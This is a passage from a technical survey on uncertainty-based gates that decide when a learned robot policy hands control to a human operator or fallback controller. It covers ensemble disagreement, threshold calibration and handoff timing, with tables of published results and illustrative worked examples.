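*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) notes that most distillation methods copy only the ensemble's average, which discards the disagreement. Its student network has a shared body and one head for each ensemble member. This student captured the ensemble's uncertainty on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs with slightly more parameters than a plain student. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, 2019) instead trains one network to output a distribution over the members' predictions. On image datasets, that network detected unfamiliar inputs better than a student that had copied only the average.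 *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea beyond classification and restores the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The student also needs inputs on which the members disagree. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, found that ordinary distillation transfers little diversity, especially when the members have almost no training error. They therefore altered the images to find ones on which the members disagreed. Similarly, if five policies give almost identical outputs on every demonstration, a student trained only on those demonstrations would learn that the spread is always near zero. A builder can add recordings of the robot's own runs, recordings from other rooms, or altered images. These need no expert labels because the ensemble's outputs serve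 as the training targets. On inputs far from the training data, the student's estimate of the spread may be unreliable because it comes from a single network.

The table compares the costs of these designs. A set of weights means the weights of one ordinary network.

| Design | Training runs | Weights stored | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 5 | 5 sets | 5 passes |
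| Trunk with five heads | 1 | 1 set and 4 extra heads | 1 trunk pass and 5 head passes |
| Dropout with ten masks | 1 | 1 set | 10 passes |
| BatchEnsemble, five members | 1 | Just over 1 set | About 5 passes, in one batch |
| MIMO, three members | 1 | Just over 1 set | About 1 pass |
| Packed ensemble, five members | 1 | 0.8 sets in the example | About 0.8 passes |
| Epinet | 1, and a small one for the epinet | Just over 1 set | 1 pass and many very small ones |
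| Distilled ensemble | 5, then 1 | 1 set | 1 pass |

### Sampling one policy repeatedly

A gate can also draw several actions from one diffusion policy or similar generative policy and measure their spread. This needs no extra training or memory. In *RESETTLE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed sampling with two large robot policies. Generating two samples took about as long as generating one, about 109 ms with QwenPI and about 297 ms with FastWAM.

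However, the samples all come from the same weights, so their spread measures the variety of actions the policy learned, such as two good routes around an obstacle. A policy that wasn't trained on such obstacles may give the same wrong action every time. To measure what a policy hasn't learned, a gate has to compare the outputs of models with different weights.

Lee and Har tested this difference. They made four altered copies of $\pi_{0.5}$ by adding small random changes to some of its weights, and gave all five versions the same starting noise. The comparison method kept the weights fixed and varied the noise. They scored each method by its AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones, where chance is 0.5. Across 12 sets of altered simulated tasks, changing the weights scored 0.866 on average and changing the noise scored 0.814. The gap was largest when objects had moved. Changing the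 weights then scored 0.640, and changing the noise scored 0.484, slightly worse than chance. Two versions did almost as well as five, scoring 0.852 for weights and 0.806 for noise.

On a real arm trained with a green cup and then tested with a black one, the scores were 0.862 and 0.803. A detector that measured only how unfamiliar the policy's internal features were scored 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity predicts failure better when the robot has just one task.

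Lee and Har changed the weights in nearly every layer of the part that processes images and language, so a robot has to repeat most of the computation for each version. They report no latencies. The size of the changes also needs tuning. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the arm, where 0.3 lowered the score to 0.400. They chose the arm's setting using 10 failed and 20 successful runs, so a builder needs some failed runs even though the method requires no training.

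Sampling can still be useful. Chen and colleagues triggered a correction when two samples differed by more than a threshold at two decisions in a row. Across seven kinds of disturbance in simulation, this rule triggered a correction in 78% to 100% of failed runs but also in 9% to 43% of successful ones. Some of these false alarms may occur because the policy has learned more than one way to do the task. If two routes stay open for ten decisions and the samples differ half the time, there is about an 86% chance that they differ twice in a row at some point. False alarms did little harm in this system because the correction was a single small movement, after which the policy resumed control, but they would be more disruptive if they handed control to a person.

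#### Comparing plans the robot has already made

Large policies usually plan a chunk of several actions at once. As *SAFE* (2025) describes, the robot executes the first part of the chunk and then plans a new one from a new observation. The unused end of the old chunk covers the same time steps as the start of the new one, so a gate can compare the two without drawing extra samples.

Seligmann and colleagues built such a check. It averages the difference between the overlapping actions and divides by the speed of the planned movement, because a gap of 1 cm matters more during slow, precise work. They combined it with a measure of how far the policy's internal features lie from those in the training data. The two measures together raised the time per decision from 77 to 78 ms for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA, a smaller policy.

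Seligmann and colleagues compared these checks with three detectors that use 32 samples each. The detectors were too slow to run live, so the researchers ran them on recordings. The next table shows the average area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) in simulation.

| Check | Extra action samples | X-VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the plans already made | None | 0.96 | 0.75 |
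| Spread of 32 sampled plans | 31 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Overlap between two sets of 32 sampled plans | 31 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The check that needs no extra computation always performed close to the best, while the one that needs the most performed best with one policy and worst with the other. But the check without extra computation needs overlapping plans, so it does not work on a robot that executes every chunk to the end. It also misses failures in which the policy sticks to a wrong plan, such as stopping early or ignoring the instruction.

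### Measured costs of a small ensemble

Römer and colleagues give the clearest figures for how much computation a real ensemble adds on a robot. They reduced the computation needed to compare their fine-tuned policies in stages, by using fewer members, checking fewer of the steps that turn noise into an action, and starting from fewer noise samples. The last row is the noisy copy described earlier.

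| Members | Steps checked | Noise samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| 1 and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Judging by the reported ratios, the policy alone takes about 170 ms per decision and the four-member version about 420 ms. Going from two members to four nearly triples the added time because the method compares every pair of members. With two members, the fastest settings cut the added time by almost two-thirds and lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.03. The noisy copy saves little further time, and its main advantage is that it needs no second training run.

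On the same real-robot runs, even the noisy copy scored 14 to 25 percentage points higher than two detectors that sample a single policy. For a large policy with room for one more model, these results suggest that a second set of weights is more useful than more samples from the first, though they come from only three tasks.

### When to run the check

Even a fast check cannot respond to an event that happens between two observations. The delay before the gate gets a result is the wait for the next check plus the time the check takes. The table uses the illustrative robot with 20 ms steps and assumes the slower checks run on a second processor.

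| Schedule | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, shared trunk (10 ms) | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Every fifth step, five networks (30 ms) | 80 ms | 130 ms |
| Once per chunk of ten actions, five networks | 130 ms | 230 ms |
| Once per chunk, after two high readings in a row | 330 ms | 430 ms |

A gripper moving at 0.25 metres per second covers less than 1 cm in 30 ms and about 11 cm in 430 ms. The handoff itself adds to these times.

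Rules that wait for several high readings keep brief fluctuations from causing handoffs but add delay. Seligmann and colleagues smooth their overlap score by giving each new reading a weight of 0.1 and the previous smoothed score a weight of 0.9. If the raw score jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there, the smoothed score crosses the threshold on the seventh reading. With a new plan every 0.2 seconds, that takes 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. Their feature check needs no smoothing and raised alarms earlier, though less accurately.

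Lee and Har take one reading per chunk of 16 actions and average the last five. They recorded the arm's state 30 times per second. If the arm also executed 30 actions per second, five chunks lasted about 2.7 seconds. They tested on recorded inputs, so their results don't show whether a person or a fallback controller could have taken over in time.

The members can also take turns. In the illustrative robot, one member chooses the action at every step while the other four take turns running beside it, one per step, so each step takes 12 ms. If all the members disagree, the gate detects it at the next step. If only one disagrees with the acting member, the gate may need four steps, or 80 ms, to reach it. The robot also loses the accuracy that comes from averaging, because it executes a single member's action.

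Another option is to run a fast check at every step and the full ensemble only when the fast check flags a step. If the fast check takes 1 ms and flags 5% of steps, and the ensemble takes 30 ms, the average time per step is 2.5 ms. But each flagged step takes 31 ms, which is over the limit, so the robot has to slow down, hold still or carry out a few commands that the ensemble has not checked. The full ensemble also never runs on a failure that the fast check misses. If the fast check flags 90% of failures and the ensemble confirms 80% of those, the two together catch 72%. Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm when either of their two checks does, which misses fewer failures but lets through false alarms from both.

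A separate vision-language model can serve as the slower check, since it may recognise when the robot is confidently doing the wrong task. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one such monitor took 107 ms per check. They note that checking often uses a lot of computing, while checking less often delays the response. If the monitor runs in the background while the robot keeps moving, it may judge an outdated image.

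## Setting the threshold and the budget for human help

Disagreement has no natural unit. If a builder records a gripper's proposed movements in millimetres instead of centimetres, their variance becomes 100 times larger, although the ensemble members disagree as much as before. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven uncertainty scores for deciding when a robot should act. Because the scores can have different scales, the study set their thresholds to give the same coverage, the share of cases in which the robot acts.

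A fixed threshold can fit a new task badly. Hoque and colleagues ran SafeDAgger on their ring task with a discrepancy threshold of 0.008. This threshold marked about 20% of states as unsafe, and the robot requested help 334 times in 10,000 steps. ThriftyDAgger, which computes its thresholds from its own data, made 84 requests.

A builder can set the threshold using the moments when people took control, a limit on requests for help, the penalties assigned to failures and handoffs, or data from successful runs.

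### Learning from people who take over

In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained an ensemble to drive a car and derived its threshold from a human driver's decisions.

1. The ensemble trains on a recording of the driver.
2. The learned policy drives while the driver watches. If the car enters a state that the driver considers unsafe, the driver takes control, steers back to safety and then returns control.
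3. At each takeover, the program logs the ensemble's doubt. It computes the variance of each output (steering angle and speed) across the members, and combines the variances as the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. The training data gain only the driver's actions during these recoveries, and the ensemble trains again.
5. After the last round, the threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the logged doubts.

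The last quarter of the logged takeovers comes from policies that most resemble the finished one. If the log contains 40 takeovers and the last ten have doubt values of 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.18, the threshold is their mean, 0.09.

In the experiment, the car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The first recording contained 10,000 steps, and each of five further rounds added at most 2,000 more. Kelly and colleagues then ran the finished policy in simulation, starting from some states with doubt below the threshold and others with doubt above it. All starting states came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds.

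| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent above the threshold as below it, and road departures about 20 times as frequent. A second test used doubt to label each point on 40 random road layouts as safe or unsafe, and compared the labels with the actual free space. The learned threshold was close to the best one on every measure tried. On one layout mapped in detail, a slightly higher threshold labelled dangerous areas as safe, and a slightly lower one was too cautious.

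These results show that the threshold separates safer states from riskier ones. Kelly and colleagues proposed automatic handoff only as future work, so they didn't test whether a handoff at the threshold would come in time.

Using the mean as the threshold also makes the gate less sensitive than the driver. In the example log, only three of the ten takeovers had a doubt above 0.09, so a gate with that threshold would have left the robot in control at the other seven. A builder who wants the gate to catch most of the moments when the driver took over could use a low percentile of the log instead, but this would cause more false alarms. The builder can't estimate how many from the log, because it contains no readings from stretches when the driver didn't take over.

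The logged doubt also depends on how quickly the driver reacts. If a driver takes a second to notice a problem and turn the wheel, the log records the doubt one second too late. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit tasks where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger.

### Starting from a budget

Hoque and colleagues start from how much help is available. They define the burden on the operator as

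$$B = C \cdot (L + I),$$

where $C$ is the expected number of times per episode that control passes to the operator. $L$ is the latency of the switch, counted in time steps and including the switch back, and $I$ is the expected number of actions the operator takes per intervention.

The latency $L$ can change which of two gates has the lower burden. In successful training episodes on the ring task, SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 requests and 19.8 operator actions, and ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 requests and 43.6 actions, so their burdens are $3.89L + 19.8$ and $0.88L + 43.6$. With no latency, SafeDAgger's burden is less than half of ThriftyDAgger's. The two are equal at a latency of about 8 steps, and at 30 steps SafeDAgger's burden is 137 and ThriftyDAgger's is 70. The formula leaves out the time an operator spends watching the robot, so it understates the burden of human-gated systems.

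Hoque and colleagues found it hard to limit the burden on the human directly, so ThriftyDAgger limits only how often the robot asks for help. The builder sets $\alpha_h$, the target share of time steps on which the robot asks, which was 1% in their experiments.

1. The program computes the disagreement and the risk for the states that the robot's policy has visited.
2. It sets the disagreement threshold to the value that only 1% of those states exceed, which is the 99th percentile. It sets the risk threshold in the same way.
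3. The robot requests help if either number exceeds its threshold.
4. The operator keeps control until the risk falls below its median and the squared difference between the operator's and the robot's actions falls below its average.
5. After each episode, the program updates the thresholds and retrains the policy and the risk estimate.

With 5,000 recorded states, for example, the disagreement threshold would be the value that 50 of them exceed.

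The risk is $1 - Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task. The training target for $Q$ is 1 in states where the task is complete and $0.9999 \times Q$ of the next state in all others. The discount is so weak that a robot certain to finish in 175 steps still has a $Q$ of about 0.98. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only in states like those in its training data and rely on the disagreement test in other states.

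The median in step 4 is much stricter than the 99th percentile in step 2, which makes interventions longer and less frequent. During training on the ring task, each intervention lasted about 49 operator actions, compared with about 5 for SafeDAgger.

#### What the budget limits

On the ring task, disagreement triggered switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. Both are close to the 1% target, but that target applies to each test separately, so together they can reach about 2%. The same effect appears in the number of requests divided by the steps under robot control, which was 1.4% on the ring task, 2.3% when a physical robot routed a cable, and 2.6% when a simulated robot stacked blocks. A builder who wants 1% in total could set each test's target to 0.5%, or find the single percentile for both tests at which at least one of them triggers on 1% of the recorded states.

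The budget limits the number of requests but not the operator's time. On the ring task, the operator controlled the robot for 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps. If the robot requests help at a rate $p$ per step under its own control, and each request occupies the operator for $L + I$ steps, the operator is busy for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{p(L+I)}{1 + p(L+I)}.$$

If the policy requests help on 1% of the steps it controls and each request leads to 50 steps by the human, the human is in control a third of the time. To keep that share to 10%, the request rate would have to be about 0.22%.

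Setting the threshold at a quantile also fixes the rate of requests, regardless of how well the policy works. A 1% budget produces requests even if the policy would succeed every time, and allows no more of them if it would fail in half its episodes. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the driver took over less in the final round because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe areas. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget, for example by lowering it at night, when few operators are available, and setting it higher during training than after it.

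#### Results with a 1% budget

The next table compares gates on the ring task over 10,000 training steps. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter rule for returning control. The last column shows how often the finished policy succeeded without help.

| Gate | Requests | Steps under operator control | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
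| Operator decides (HG-DAgger) | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| Disagreement only | 87 | 936 | 49 |
| Risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49 |
| Both (ThriftyDAgger) | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy and made about as many requests for help as the disagreement gate, but it also collected more than four times as many operator actions to learn from, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, since the risk gate collected more operator actions than HG-DAgger and produced a worse policy. On the block-stacking task, HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 56 of 100 trials, ThriftyDAgger's in 52, the disagreement gate's in 31, and the risk gate's in 8.

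In the cable task, a da Vinci surgical robot had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only camera images. Without help, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which method is better. A policy cloned from the initial demonstrations never succeeded. With an operator available, the ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger policies both succeeded in all 15 trials.

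Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once as the robots did the ring task for 350 time steps. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime sounded, then helped the waiting robots in order. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game.

| Gate | Interventions | Successes | Card pairs found |
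|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, against 5.1 for the next best methods, and participants did better at the game. Participants reported less frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. These results support using long, infrequent interventions when an operator has other work to do. But with ThriftyDAgger the operator still spent about half the time controlling a robot, taking 179 actions in 350 time steps.

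### Weighing failures against handoffs

If a robot continues alone and fails with probability $p$, the expected cost is $p \times C_{\text{fail}}$, where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the cost of a failure. A handoff costs $C_{\text{hand}}$. The gate should therefore hand off when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{hand}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Suppose a dropped vial takes ten minutes to clean up and a handoff takes 30 seconds of an operator's time. Cleanup takes 20 times as long as a handoff, so the robot should hand off when the chance of failure is above 5%. If cleanup took only five times as long, the threshold would be 20%.

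The builder has to map disagreement to a probability using runs in which the robot acted alone and the outcome is known. In this invented example, the builder has sorted 1,000 such runs by disagreement.

| Disagreement | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Above 0.05 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

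The failure rate first exceeds 5% in the third row, so the threshold should be 0.02. Adding up the costs confirms this. If a handoff costs 1 and a failure costs 20, the 250 handoffs and 10 remaining failures at this threshold cost 450 in total, compared with 480 at a threshold of 0.05, 600 at 0.01, and 980 with no handoffs.

Gaus and colleagues write the same calculation as

$$J(\tau) = C_{\text{err}} \cdot \text{Risk}(\tau) \cdot \text{Cov}(\tau) + C_{\text{def}} \cdot (1 - \text{Cov}(\tau)),$$

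where $\text{Cov}(\tau)$ is the coverage at threshold $\tau$, $\text{Risk}(\tau)$ is the error rate in the cases where the robot acts, and $C_{\text{err}}$ and $C_{\text{def}}$ are the costs of an error and a handoff. They applied it to classifiers that recognise human activities, a task in which the choice of threshold affected outcomes far more than the choice of uncertainty score. As the cost ratio rose from 0.5 to 20, the best threshold fell from 1.0, at which the robot acts on every prediction, to 0.236.

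The formula assumes that a handoff has a fixed cost and that the fallback controller never fails. If the fallback fails with probability $q$, the condition becomes $p > q + C_{\text{hand}}/C_{\text{fail}}$. A fallback that fails 3% of the time raises the cut-off in the vial example from 5% to 8%. In a simple simulation, Gaus and colleagues replaced a fallback that waited safely with one that drove straight ahead, and costs and collisions rose substantially.

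The main weakness of this method is that it needs examples of failure, which are expensive to collect on a physical robot. The third row of the example has nine failures in 150 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 11%. That range includes the 5% cut-off, so there isn't enough data to choose between thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05. The most serious failures are often the rarest, which makes their rates the hardest to estimate.

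The failure rate also has to rise with disagreement, which it barely did within tasks in Keller and colleagues' tests. If a robot should hand off when its failure rate exceeds 5%, and the rate were 4% at every level of disagreement, it should never hand off. If the rate were 6% at every level, it should always hand off. In either case, a disagreement threshold wouldn't help.

A learned estimate of success, such as ThriftyDAgger's $Q$, is meant to be a probability, but a builder would still have to check it against real outcomes before comparing it with 5%. This is because Hoque and colleagues require only that it separate risky states from others, and they set its threshold by quantile.

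### Rates per step and per episode

A false-alarm rate per step can look low and still interrupt most episodes. An episode of the ring task can last 175 steps. If the gate raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a full-length episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{175} \approx 0.83.$$

To keep the rate to 5% per episode, the rate per step would have to be about 0.03%, or one step in 3,400.

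Disagreement that is high at one step tends to stay high at the next, so false alarms come in clusters. If each cluster lasted ten steps, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt roughly 16% of episodes, instead of the 83% expected if steps were independent. A builder therefore can't work out the rate per episode from the rate per step without knowing how the alarms cluster. Chen and colleagues use a quantile threshold and also require several high readings in a row, which removes isolated alarms.

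### Calibrating on whole episodes

Conformal calibration avoids the problem by treating each episode as one observation. The builder records $N$ successful runs that the ensemble did not train on and finds the highest disagreement in each. The threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ per episode is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 59 runs and a rate of 5%, $k = 60 \times 0.95 = 57$, so the threshold is the 57th smallest maximum.

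If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, that run's maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 60 maxima. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top three, which has a probability of 3/60, or 5%. This argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or about how steps in a run depend on each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states its guarantee this way, as a limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

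The argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded maximum is high enough to guarantee a 5% rate, and a 1% rate takes at least 99 runs.

Even when the assumption holds, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of runs the builder might have recorded, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. With 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the gate's true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 59 runs, the chance is about 6%.

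#### A surgical robot

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a da Vinci robot. They calibrated each detector on 19 successful runs per task with a 5% target, so each threshold was the largest of the 19 maxima. They tested the detectors on 80 new successful runs and 320 failed ones.

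One detector used changes in the disagreement among three policies. It raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successful runs, well within the target, but caught only 32.2% of the failures. Huang and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether the wrist camera's view changes as a learned model predicts. It also raised two false alarms, but it caught 95.6% of the failures.

The gap shows that conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the limit. The disagreement detector caught 19 of 20 dropped needles, but it missed all 20 runs in which the needle slipped in the gripper and all 10 in which the camera image froze. A frozen image can still look familiar, so the policies may well agree. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on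 the test runs, the disagreement detector still caught only 34.4% of failures.

The limit applies to each detector separately, so two detectors with a 5% rate can interrupt up to 10% of successful runs if either can trigger a handoff. Allowing each 2.5% brings the total back to at most 5%, but each detector then needs at least 39 calibration runs.

#### When conditions change

Römer and colleagues set the threshold for each task at the 0.9 quantile of the maximum detector scores from 10 or 20 successful runs, so about 90% of successful test runs should have passed without an alarm. Two of their three sets of tests changed the conditions, for example by adding unfamiliar objects to the scene. Across all three sets, 81% of successful runs passed when the detector measured disagreement between two policies, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that measured how unfamiliar the camera images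 were. Those two detectors flagged harmless changes, which the guarantee does not cover because it assumes unchanged conditions.

The small calibration sets may explain part of the shortfall. With 10 runs, the plain 0.9 quantile lies near the ninth smallest maximum, and a new run's maximum exceeds the ninth smallest with probability 2/11, or about 18%. The conformal formula uses the tenth smallest instead. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures by tracking the objects in a scene, also uses the plain quantile, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

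*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other changes that break the guarantee, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and a different operator. A builder can test for them by having the gate record alarms without handing off, then counting the alarms in successful runs. A real handoff would hide whether the policy would have succeeded. If the false-alarm rate were still 5%, 40 successful runs would produce two alarms on average, and six or more only about 1.4% of the time, so six alarms would be a strong sign that the threshold is out of date.

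#### Thresholds that vary with time

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls a constant threshold based on each episode's maximum score simple but conservative. Suppose the ensemble members usually disagree by about 0.1 while a robot carries an object and by 0.8 while it grasps one. The maximum comes from the grasp, so the threshold might be 1.0. A disagreement of 0.5 while carrying would then not trigger a handoff, even though it is five times the normal level.

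*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore uses a threshold that changes over the course of the run, and *Robot-WATCHDOG* builds its threshold the same way. The program averages the successful runs at each time step, finds the furthest each run rises above that average, and takes a quantile of these distances as the margin to add to the average. If the margin is 0.2, the threshold is 0.3 while the robot carries and 1.0 while it grasps, so the reading of 0.5 while it carries raises an alarm.

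A threshold that changes during the task is sensitive to timing. If the robot begins its grasp two seconds later than usual, a normal reading of 0.8 is compared with a threshold meant for another part of the task. Huang and colleagues found no general advantage for this kind of threshold. With it, disagreement still caught 32.2% of failures but raised three false alarms instead of two. Their own detector raised no false alarms but caught fewer failures, 87.5%. A third detector, which measured the spread of actions sampled from one policy, did much worse. It caught 10.0% of failures, down from 29.4%, and raised false alarms in 17.5% of successful runs, up from none.

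### Recalibrating after the policy learns

Each time the ensemble trains on new data, its disagreement changes and the old threshold no longer fits. Suppose calibration gave a threshold of 0.40 and the members then trained on an operator's corrections. They now agree more closely, and the same calibration would give 0.15. The old threshold misses a failing run whose disagreement peaks at 0.30, twice the new threshold.

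ThriftyDAgger updates its thresholds after every episode. Anyone who copies this has to recompute the disagreement on old states with the current ensemble, because the stored values come from earlier versions.

If the program recomputes the threshold using only steps on which the gate left the robot in control, every step above the old threshold is missing. The new 99th percentile is therefore lower, and the robot requests help more often. If the policy did not change, ten rounds of this would lower the threshold until it flagged about 9.6% of the original steps instead of 1%. ThriftyDAgger's procedure includes runs in which the robot's policy acts alone, and a builder can take the percentiles from those runs instead.

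Conformal calibration is too slow to repeat after every small update. If a policy succeeds 73% of the time, collecting 59 successful runs for calibration takes about 81 attempts. A builder can use a budget for help requests while the policy is still learning, then freeze the policy and calibrate on whole episodes before deployment.

Online conformal methods instead adjust the threshold as results arrive. In a simple version, the threshold rises by $0.95\eta$ after each successful run with a false alarm and falls by $0.05\eta$ after each successful run without one, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The rises and falls balance when 5% of successful runs have a false alarm. But each update depends on whether an alarm was false, and people usually can't tell once an operator has taken over.

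*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) addresses a similar gap in training, where the expert labels only some of the steps. Its method, ConformalDAgger, updates its uncertainty estimate from these occasional labels, uses the estimate to detect when the expert's behavior changes, and then requests more feedback. A threshold fixed at a quantile of past disagreement could miss such a change, because the ensemble members can all still predict the expert's old behavior.

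## Handing over control and giving it back

A well-chosen threshold makes the robot raise the alarm at useful moments, but the alarm prevents a failure only if whoever receives control can respond in time and recover from the state the robot has reached by then.

### The lead-time budget

Counting from the moment the trouble starts, a handoff succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{fail}}.$$

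Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the delay before the gate raises the alarm, $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time until the receiver has control, $t_{\text{recover}}$ is the time the receiver needs to make the robot safe, and $t_{\text{fail}}$ is the time until the failure would happen.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second towards a staircase that its policy does not recognise. The ensemble members start to disagree when the stairs are 5 metres away, so the robot has 5 seconds before it reaches them. The gate waits for several high readings, which takes half a second. These times and the others in the table are invented.

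| Receiver | Detect | Respond | Recover | Total | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 1.0 s | 1.6 s | 3.4 s |
| Operator watching this robot | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Remote operator busy with other work | 0.5 s | 10.0 s | 1.5 s | 12.0 s | −7.0 s |

The same alarm comes early enough for two of the receivers but too late for the busy operator. For the operator to help, the ensemble members would have to start disagreeing 12 metres from the stairs, which may be farther than the robot's sensors reach.

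Some measurements suggest 10 seconds is realistic for a busy operator. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site and check the objects it had detected. After an alert, the robot took an average of 11.0 seconds to resume effective exploration under one alert rule and 14.0 under another, and the difference was not statistically significant. These times include the person's response and the recovery.

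The standard deviations, 10.4 and 11.9 seconds, were almost as large as the averages, so a builder should allow time for slow responses. If individual recovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 11 seconds, about one in twenty would be longer than 33 seconds.

When an operator is slow to respond, a robot can hand control to two receivers in turn. In the example, the robot first brakes to a stop, which takes 1.6 seconds, and then calls the operator. After that, a response time of 10 or even 60 seconds only adds idle time. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes that the robot can pause its task while it waits for a person to take control.

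### Who can take over

The receivers differ in what they can handle as well as in speed.

| Receiver | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | Understands new situations and responds within seconds | Has to watch one robot all the time |
| Remote operator with many robots | Has the same understanding at a lower cost per robot | May be busy, and has to work out what is happening first |
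| Braking or holding still | Almost immediate, and needs no learned model | Makes no progress, and is unsafe in some states |
| Classical planner | Follows explicit rules and can finish the task | Needs an accurate picture of the scene, and may be slow |
| Learned recovery policy | Responds within a fraction of a second and can correct a grasp or a pose | May be as lost as the main policy in an unfamiliar state |

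A fallback controller that uses the same sensors as the policy can miss the same hazards. If glare hides a glass door from the camera, a planner that builds its map from the same images will plan a path through the door. A bumper switch or a laser scanner would give the fallback controller independent information.

If the policy keeps moving the robot while the operator responds, the operator takes over in a worse state than the one that set off the alarm. A grasp that was slightly off may by then have become a dropped vial. The gate therefore has to estimate whether the operator will still be able to recover after the response delay. The reset critics in Leave no Trace and the safety filters for learned world models make similar estimates for automatic fallback policies, but not for a person who takes several seconds to respond.

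### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm that moves at 0.25 metres per second and slows at 2 metres per second squared stops within 1.6 cm. If it is carrying a closed container through empty space, it can hold that position for as long as necessary.

A car on a motorway can't safely respond to model disagreement just by braking to a stop. Suppose it travels at 30 metres per second, with a second vehicle 30 metres behind at the same speed, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second vehicle travels 45 metres before it starts to slow. That is 15 metres more than the gap, so it hits the first car. Even if the car stops safely, it is now an obstacle in a traffic lane. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer but takes longer and requires a fallback controller that can steer, detect other traffic and change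 lanes.

Walking robots have a similar problem. Mid-stride, a two-legged robot can be falling forwards and relying on its next step to catch itself. If the gate freezes its joints, it topples. A better fallback would finish the step and then stand with both feet on the ground, but that fallback has to work in the same state that was difficult for the policy. An arm pressing on something can also do harm by holding still, because it keeps pressing.

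The gate may therefore need different fallbacks for different states, and in some states it may be better not to hand off at all. Hoel and colleagues' simulated truck kept its learned policy in control when it was too close to a junction to stop in time. A builder can list the states in which the robot could safely wait for a minute, such as standing on level ground with an empty gripper. The lead-time budget must then include the time to reach the nearest of these states.

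### Control that flips back and forth

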